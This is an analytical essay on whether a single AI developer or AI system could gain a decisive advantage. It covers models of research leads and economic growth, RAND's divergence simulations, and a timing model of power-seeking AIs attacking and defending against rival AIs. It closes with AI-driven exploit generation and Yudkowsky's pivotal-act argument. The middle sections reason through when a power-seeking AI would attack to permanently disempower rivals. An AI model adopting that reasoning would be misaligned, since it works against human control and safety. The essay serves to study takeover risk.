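TasteVal doesn't test how well AIs choose which problems to work on, and they seem worse at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time, and another human an estimated 77 per cent.

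If choosing problems and inventing new kinds of AI remain human work, they will limit how fast research can go. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace and the rest has to wait for them, research cannot go more than ten times as fast, however quick the AIs are. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent. Even full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory could still face diminishing returns and a shortage of chips.

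A more direct measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AIs can complete reliably. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. The leading closed developers were at most about three months apart in early 2026. With a two-month lead, the leader's AI could handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the follower's. For a sixteenfold difference at the same lag, the doubling time would have to fall to two weeks. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but no measured trend is close to that rate.

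### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Christiano's objection to the idea of a single dominant project was that a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world put together. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought a project could get far ahead anyway. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI would become able to dominate the world.

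Kokotajlo first argued that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination at several times since the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should have the same effect.

Kokotajlo showed how a project could get such a lead by imagining several projects that each discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries slightly faster than any other project and its hoard grows faster. Its lead over the second-best project grows even though it doesn't out-research the world as a whole. Leaks could undo this, but Kokotajlo did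 not expect spies and gossips to work 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company could cover its losses for years, as DeepMind's parent company had done.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has hoarded 30 ideas and its rivals find 10 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals find 100 a year and need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 hoarded ideas.

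Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research helps every project, like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. By this reasoning, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

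In a reply below the review, Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely research is spread among projects, the harder it is for one of them to keep its lead. He still thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still suspected that such an advantage was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. By then, though, he had become more interested in other points of no return, such as many AI systems turning against humans together.

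One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that the original model was rough. The reader's suggestion seems right to me, because a navy wins by having better ships, however many months its enemy would need to copy them.

The flaw then matters less when projects stop sharing. If AIs do most of the research inside companies that publish nothing, projects gain less from each other's work. The follower stays about the same amount of time behind, but the gap in ideas widens as everyone accelerates. For the time lag to grow, the leader needs some advantage beyond its head start. Kokotajlo lists several. Being known as the leader attracts talent and investment, more users may supply more data, and large companies can lobby for rules that slow their competitors.

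### Economies that grow faster as they get bigger

Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world applies similar reasoning to whole economies. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same percentage rate, American output will still be eight times as large a century later.

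AI and robots that could do all human work might change this. A country could spend its output on more AIs and robots, which would produce more output to spend the same way. Its economy would grow faster as it got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

He models this kind of growth by assuming that an economy's percentage growth rate is a constant k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output at time t is then Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is starting output.

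If two economies start at 2 and 1, with k = 1, then at t = 0.4 the larger has reached 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. At t = 0.49 they are at 100 and 1.96, and the ratio is 51. The smaller economy reaches 2, where the larger one began, at t = 0.5, so it starts half a unit of time behind. Like the second car, it stays that far behind, even as the ratio rises without limit.

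Taken literally, the equation makes the larger economy's output infinite at t = 0.5, so it can only describe growth until the economy nears physical limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it, and finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow doubling in weeks. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, the others would catch up, unless the leader had already taken resources they could not get back. Davidson's main example of such a resource is solar energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

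The equation also treats each economy as self-contained. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone alone, the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the others, because it would be larger than all of them combined. It might not have to stop, since threatening to do so would let it insist on deals that preserved its lead.

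Davidson thinks that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's can. It would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 per cent.

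Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover how to build the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, their shares would stay the same, and a fast-growing economy would soon make up the loss. Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. He takes the spread of technology to other countries more seriously than any of these objections.

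A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, with nine months before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake that in nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that soon after AI matches humans, capital would take about a year to double, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He later added that the relevant AI would be the far better one that exists after a burst of software progress, which makes the scenario more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely.

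### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

Davidson's equation leaves out catching up, so the larger economy always wins. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models both the forces that widen a lead and those that narrow it. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. Such an advantage does not imply that the leader can force others to obey.

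The model has two blocs of countries and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (T), how widely they deploy it (D) and their hardware (H). These gaps, together with a gap in ordinary capital, determine the income gap (Y). All are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After an initial head start fades, the gaps change at these rates:

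- Technology: λ_T × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)
- Deployment: ρ × T + λ_D × D − τ × (D − H, if positive)
- Hardware: μ × Y + λ_H × H

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, as the follower copies the leader or otherwise catches up. A positive λ_T means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the technology gap is self-reinforcing. Sytsma treats a positive λ_T as the mark of an intelligence explosion.

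A lead can also widen when λ_T is negative. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wider use of AI supplies experience that improves it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). With enough hardware, the lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λ_T × λ_D. If both λs are −0.2, for example, their product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are each just over 0.2. When hardware is scarce, the lead can instead grow through a different loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware (μ), runs more AI, learns from it and earns more.

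Sytsma simulated 4,000 cases over 20 years, drawing each value at random from a wide range:

| What the value controls | Range |
|---|---|
| Whether a technology gap closes or feeds itself (λ_T) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| How fast a deployment gap closes (λ_D) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| How fast a hardware gap closes (λ_H) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| How much deployment improves technology (β) | 0 to 1 |
| How much better technology increases deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 |
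| How much an income gap increases hardware investment (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| How tightly hardware limits deployment (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Productivity of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 times |
| Yearly rate of capital depreciation | 7 to 12 per cent |
| Strength of each initial advantage | 0 to 1 |

Capital's share of income was fixed at 0.3. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. The next table gives the percentage of cases with each outcome after 20 years.

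| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
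| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, so many of the cases counted as divergent were mild.

Of the 2,024 cases that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_T and took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone, because hardware shortages usually limited wider deployment.

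Most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for λ_T, so these percentages are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew λ_T evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 per cent of cases, and in this model a positive λ_T always makes the gap widen. Among the roughly 1,500 cases with a negative λ_T, only 82, or between 5 and 6 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap.

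The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma began with an estimate of how much automation would speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals have copied what they can. Some evidence supports the first assumption, but the second is a guess about the point in dispute. The calculation also gives the leader a constant yearly gain, whereas the model makes the gain proportional to the existing gap, which is a stronger assumption once the gap is large.

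Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by acting when the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures against its supply chains and infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each policy prevented the 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

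| Cause of the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other feedback | Full-stack denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Other feedback | Ecosystem containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps from intelligence explosions if the follower began soon enough. But the poor results against intelligence explosions partly reflect how powerful Sytsma chose to make each policy. Medium denial lowers λ_T by only 0.04, so if λ_T starts at 0.30, it is still 0.26 afterwards and the gap still adds to its own growth. The better results against other kinds of feedback come from only about 80 cases.

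The model also keeps every λ constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and some that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a large size. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, but finds that a decisive advantage could still arise without this assumption.

Finally, Sytsma assumes that alignment holds, meaning that AIs reliably pursue their operators' aims and remain under human oversight. Every lead in the simulations therefore belongs to the bloc that built the AI. If alignment failed, a bloc could have a hundred times its rival's income but no control over the systems that produced it. The model also leaves out the possibility that a leader might slow down to make its AIs safe and lose part of its head start.

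## Whether a lead can be turned into control over rivals

A developer that is far ahead controls its rivals only if it can disable or overrule them before they can protect themselves. In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a problem of timing. They consider AIs that seek power for themselves, but much of their arithmetic would also apply to a government or company that used its AI against a rival's.

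### Attack time, defence time and lag

Their Lag-Attack-Defence model has two AIs, a leader and a follower, and four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It can end before the AI is superintelligent, so "takeoff" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere.
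- *Lag* (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. A finished defence stops every attack. In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the follower defends as soon as it can.

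If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader attacks at TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader prevails if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so we can subtract it, which leaves

AT < DT + LT

The follower can therefore hold off the leader only if the lag plus the time it needs to defend is shorter than the time the leader needs to attack. If an attack and a defence each take 50 days, the leader wins with any lag at all. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins however quick the defence is, because it completes its attack before the follower's takeoff is over.

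Takeoff time makes no difference in the model, because the leader's superiority doesn't matter if the follower's defence is ready. Much of the debate, however, is about how fast takeoff will be. Bostrom, for example, argued that a faster takeoff leaves the leader further ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard it as an open question whether the model or Bostrom's picture is more realistic.

Speed can still matter indirectly, by changing the other three quantities. Suppose an attack takes 180 days, a defence takes 30, and the lag is 90. The follower is safe, because the attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined (120 days). If the AIs then plan and act ten times as fast, the attack takes 18 days and the defence 3. With the lag still at 90 days, the leader wins, because 18 is far less than 93. But if the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 9 days, the follower is safe again. So fast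 progress favours a single winner if it speeds up conflict more than it speeds up catching up. Kokotajlo suspects that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, which would favour a single winner.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the same arithmetic to slowing AIs down. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags by 51, so its defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If both AIs have fewer resources, and attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready on day 126. They therefore suggest limiting the resources AIs can use as one way to make a multipolar outcome more likely. They prefer that outcome because they think it is probably safer for humanity.

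### A worked example

Nobody knows these times, but we can assign probabilities to them and calculate how likely the leader is to win. The next table uses invented figures, giving the mean of each time in days with its standard deviation in brackets. The three times are independent and normally distributed. The leader prevails when DT + LT − AT is above zero. This quantity is also normally distributed. Its mean is the sum of the first two means minus the third, and its variance is the sum of the three variances.

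| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | DT + LT − AT | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (20) | 30 (10) | 90 (30) | 60 (37) | 0.95 |
| 180 (60) | 30 (10) | 90 (30) | −60 (68) | 0.19 |
| 60 (20) | 30 (10) | 30 (10) | 0 (24) | 0.50 |

In the model, tripling the attack time makes a near-certain victory unlikely, and cutting the lag from three months to one makes the contest even. Judging by public releases, the leading closed developers are between a few weeks and three months apart, a range that includes both lags. However, the lag in the model is the time between the starts of two takeoffs, not between two product launches.

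Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also describe a rougher method that needs no distributions. The leader is certain to win if either the defence time or the lag is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days might be 92 per cent confident that at least one of these conditions holds. The chance of a unipolar outcome would then be at least 92 per cent. They make a provisional case that each condition is fairly likely, with evidence on attack and defence that comes mainly from cybersecurity.

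### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still prefer not to try. A second version of the model lets the leader weigh three outcomes, each with a utility, which is a number for how much the leader values it. It can attack and win (u_win), attack and fail (u_fail), or not attack (u_none). If the leader thinks its chance of success is p, an attack has an expected utility of p × u_win + (1 − p) × u_fail. The leader attacks if this is more than u_none, which means that

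p > (u_none − u_fail) / (u_win − u_fail)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking 60, and attacking and failing 0. The threshold is then 0.6, so the leader attacks in the first row of the table, where its chance of success is 0.95, but not in the other two. If not attacking were worth 96, the threshold would be 0.96 and the leader would not attack even in the first row. If failing were worth the same as not attacking, the threshold would be zero and the leader would attack if it had any chance of success.

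Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more to an AI than failing or not attacking, since a surviving rival might get in its way or later overtake it. They expect failure to be only somewhat worse than not attacking, so even a low chance of winning would justify an attack. If winning is worth 100, not attacking 20 and failing 10, for example, a leader would attack whenever its chance of winning exceeded about 11 per cent. A leader with a 19 per cent chance would therefore attack, and would most likely fail and leave a hostile multipolar world. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as the loss of valuable trade, sanctions from other AIs, or a long war. Two of their proposals follow from the formula. People could make failure worse for the attacker, or build AIs that care little about the distant future and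 so gain less from ruling it.

The follower's choice is simpler. If it doesn't defend itself and the leader attacks, it loses everything, whereas an unnecessary defence only uses some resources. So it should defend even if it thinks its defence will probably come too late.

### Not knowing who is ahead

A follower can also attack, but it can win only if the leader has not attacked first and does not yet have a defence, which requires AT + LT < DT. These conditions are so hard to meet that an AI that knows it is behind will usually defend.

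Real developers often don't know who is ahead, because they keep their best models private. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes both AIs more likely to defend, because each becomes less confident that it would win and more worried that its rival will strike first. They suggest increasing the uncertainty.

To check this, we can treat the three averages in the first row of the table as exact, so that an attack takes 60 days, a defence takes 30, and the lag is 90. We also assume that each AI thinks it has an even chance of being ahead. Winning is worth 100, surviving behind a defence is worth 60, and a failed attack or destruction is worth 0. The next table shows the average value of each choice.

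| | Rival attacks | Rival defends |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 50 | 50 |
| AI defends | 30 | 60 |

An AI that attacks wins if it is ahead and gets nothing if it is behind, so attacking averages 50. Defending against a rival that attacks averages 30, because it works only for the AI that is ahead. The leader can attack the AI that is behind 60 days after the leader's takeoff ends, but the defence is not ready until day 120.

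An AI that knew it was ahead would get 100 by attacking, whatever its rival did. Uncertainty about who is ahead halves this, which is the effect Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe. Defending then becomes the better choice for an AI that expects its rival to defend, but an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Both AIs might therefore defend, or both might attack, depending on what each believes about the other. If an attack took 180 days, an AI could prepare its defence in time whether it was ahead or behind, and defending would be better whatever its rival did. Slow attacks are therefore a more reliable source of peace than uncertainty about who is ahead.

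Research on states is similarly mixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two governments that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. When they are nearly level, racing can be the only stable outcome, even if both believe a race will probably end in ruin, because each is more afraid of its rival moving first. Under other conditions, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will secretly continue, so the result depends on trust. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), worries about a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis even if no such strike could succeed.

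### More than two AIs

To control everyone, a leader must beat every rival, and each has its own attack time, defence time and lag. If the leader had a 95 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals, and the results were independent, it would have an 81 per cent chance of beating all four. With ten rivals, its chance of beating them all would be 60 per cent. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, which would make each one slower. More rivals would also mean more possible attackers to defend against and more parties to punish a failed attack, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a larger number of rivals to favour defence and a multipolar outcome.

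The results would probably not be independent. If all ten rivals ran their AIs on the same brand of chip and the same operating system, one flaw might expose them all, and the tenth attack would take hardly longer than the first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want AIs to differ in their weaknesses. But they also say that having more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking AIs, or to detect and disable them, and that a method that aligns one kind of AI may not work on another.

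### Unequal takeoffs and uncertain attacks

Takeoff time drops out of the inequality only because both AIs take equally long over it. If they don't, the leader prevails when

AT < DT + LT + (follower's TT − leader's TT)

A follower that copies the leader's methods might get through takeoff faster. Suppose an attack takes 80 days, a defence takes 30, and the follower lags by 90. The leader wins, because 80 is less than the defence time plus the lag, which is 120. If the follower's takeoff is 60 days shorter than the leader's, that total falls to 60 and the follower is safe. Careful safety testing by the leader has the same effect, because it lengthens the leader's takeoff. A leader whose takeoff lasted 100 days longer than the follower's would finish second, and the follower could then attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that alignment might also make an AI slightly less capable,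 which would give careless developers an advantage.

The simple model is also all-or-nothing, since a defence finished one day early stops every attack and one finished a day late stops none. Economists who study conflict normally use a formula that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. If C1 and C2 are the amounts of computing that the leader and follower spend on the conflict, the leader's chance might be

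C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where a larger m makes superior resources more decisive. If m is 1, a leader with twice the follower's computing wins two times in three, and one with sixteen times as much wins 94 per cent of the time. If m is 3, twice as much is enough for 89 per cent.

Another formula, 1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1))), uses the difference between the two amounts rather than their ratio, with k setting how much each unit counts. The two formulas give different forecasts when both sides grow quickly. If the leader goes from 2 units to 20 and the follower from 1 to 10, the ratio is still 2, so the first formula gives the same chance as before. But the difference grows from 1 to 10, so if k is 1, the second formula raises the leader's chance from 73 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff can affect the outcome on either formula, because it affects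 how much stronger the leader is when the conflict starts.

The model has only one round, so neither side can strike back. To support the claim that a leader will attack, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a failed attack is about as good for the leader as a successful defence, since both leave it alive with a hostile rival. But a leader that spent its time attacking has built no defence. If the follower survives and then attacks, the leader could lose everything. This would make failure much worse and raise the threshold for attacking.

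### Bargains and other options

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should usually be able to find an agreement that each prefers to fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs will not find one. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents may still fight if they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Both problems could affect AIs. A follower that surrendered half its chips in exchange for peace would be easier to attack afterwards, and the leader would still gain by attacking. If trade were valuable enough, though, the leader might have reason to keep its word.

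A commenter on the draft suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. The outcome would then be close to unipolar, because the AIs would jointly pursue a compromise between their goals that reflected each one's strength.

Some of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice also depends on bargaining being impossible. They suggest giving each AI less information about its rivals, so that none is confident of winning. Political scientists commonly hold that better information about relative strength helps prevent wars, because opponents who agree on who would win can settle without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise the conflict and reply that this benefit requires parties who can make a bargain and keep it. If AIs can do so, secrecy could cause wars instead of preventing them.

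The same commenter expected more realistic models to favour the leader more strongly, because a leader can use its information and resources in many ways besides attack and defence. For instance, it could hire a rival's best researchers or buy up the chips the rival needs. These steps would lengthen the lag, so a leader with no way to win today might have one in six months. The commenter also asked why the developer of a dangerous AI would adopt the paper's proposed safeguards. This objection applies more to bounded goals, which each developer would have to build into its own AI, than to resource limits, which a government could impose on everyone.

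Real followers also have more options than those in the model, which can do nothing until their own AI has finished takeoff. A government already has spies, hackers and armed forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would disable a rival's AI project before it could give that rival a monopoly on power. They compare the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence.

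If a government can sabotage a rival's project, takeoff time matters again. Suppose the government needs 100 days from the start of the rival's takeoff to notice it and sabotage the project. If the takeoff lasts 30 days and the rival needs another 60 to attack, it strikes on day 90, before the government can stop it. If the takeoff lasts 200 days, the government has plenty of time. A slow takeoff therefore makes it harder for one AI to win, though not for the reason Bostrom gave.

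### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

The offence-defence balance compares the resources or time needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite a 2019 argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that the balance can shift from favouring attackers to favouring defenders as both sides invest more. For example, if a program has many flaws and each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. But if the defender finds and repairs nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to use.

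A hypothetical program with 100 flaws shows how thorough the defender must be. The attacker and the defender search independently and are equally likely to find any particular flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
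| 99.9% | 10% |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, and they help the defender only once they find almost all the flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 per cent. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures but concludes that it is unclear which side AI will favour. A real attacker often has to complete several steps after finding a flaw, and the defender may notice any of them.

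Direct contests between AIs have not shown that attackers must win. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attack each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the system running, attackers and defenders showed no statistically significant difference in success. The sides may still have been unequal, since a small study can miss a real difference. The agents also worked under the same constraints, whereas a hospital defending old equipment may take months to install a fix.

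The delay before people install security fixes has become a serious weakness, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was while anyone who hasn't updated is still exposed. Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*). Given only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, the model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed.

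Both browsers now release updates every week, which may not be fast enough. In the model's terms, attack time here was shorter than defence time. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance, and the remedy they recommend is mostly organisational. Developers can keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and then release them faster.

AI agents may be able to find a flaw with less information than a published repair provides. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before any public repair existed. The danger is no longer confined to researchers' experiments. In November 2026 Google discovered an AI tool designed to turn security repairs into attacks, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.

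Defenders also use AI heavily. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders early access to their strongest models so that they can repair important software first. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used about one in a hundred of the flaws found by AI, and that AI was so far helping researchers find flaws more than it was helping anyone exploit them. That figure predates GLM-5.3, and attackers may still exploit older flaws later. By late October, *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) was describing an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents, many of them involving AI.

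A temporary advantage for attackers would fit all of this evidence. AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them, so the backlog grows, but each repair is permanent and the supply of old flaws is limited. But new code brings new flaws, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools built for defence can help attackers and shift the balance unpredictably. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), who call their predictions speculation, suggest that organisations might use AI to repair software themselves instead of waiting for its maker. This raises questions about whether the repairs are correct and who is liable if they are not.

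### From a break-in to lasting control

Unlike ordinary browser users, a leading AI developer defending against a rival could use its own advanced AI to repair its systems within hours, and could do much of the work before that AI finished takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a defence head start. If the follower completed its defences 60 days before the end of its takeoff, its defence time would be −60. A leader with an attack time of 60 days and a lag of 90 would then fail, because its attack would take longer than the 30 days available (90 − 60). However, the leader's AI would be months more advanced than the follower's, and might find kinds of flaw that the follower's AI could not recognise. The contests between AI agents were not designed to test the value of such a lead.

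The larger difference is that an attack in the model disempowers the rival permanently, while most cyberattacks steal data or interrupt a service. A developer that lost control of its data centres for a week could restore its AI from an offline copy, and it would still have its staff and probably its chips. To stop it permanently, the leader would have to destroy or seize these assets, or get a government to do so. A rival backed by a nuclear power could threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports Fearon's view that attempts at a first strike could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

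The attack time should therefore cover the whole campaign, of which the break-in may be the shortest part. A leader that could get into a rival's network in two days might still need six months to ensure the rival never recovered. With the lag and defence time from the worked example, lengthening the attack from two days to six months reduces the leader's chance of victory from near-certain to about one in five. An AI that could persuade officials, run factories or design new weapons might greatly shorten the later stages, but the evidence from cybersecurity gives no estimate of how much.

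## Whether the first developer would use its lead to stop the others

The timing model of attack and defence treats the leader as a single agent that attacks when the odds are good enough. If people still direct the leading AI, one of them has to order the attack, and a government may intervene first. Some AI safety researchers think a careful developer ought to give that order, because otherwise a careless one will build an AI that kills everyone.

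### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky made this argument in September 2021, partly in a group discussion that MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, later published. He imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In his scenario, the AGI becomes more capable as its owner adds computing power, and it will kill everyone if an owner adds too much before anyone has learned to align it.

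For three months to two years, only a few actors would have this technology, and they might all keep it at a safe level. After that, too many would have it. In Yudkowsky's illustration, DeepMind gets it first, another developer follows a year later, and after about two years it starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that have stolen the code from each other. In a later essay, *AGI Ruin*, he expected five more actors to have it two years after the first. He thought that even if the first three owners were careful, the fourth would raise the AI above a safe level.

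An agreement among the first few owners would not bind later ones. Yudkowsky doubted that even a handful of major governments could stop the later owners, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. So someone with an early AGI would have to use it during the window to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was an AGI designing microscopic machines that reproduce in the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. He meant this only to show how much power the act would need. He had in mind a different act that would be easier to align an AGI to perform, but he did not name it because it was also far from politically acceptable.

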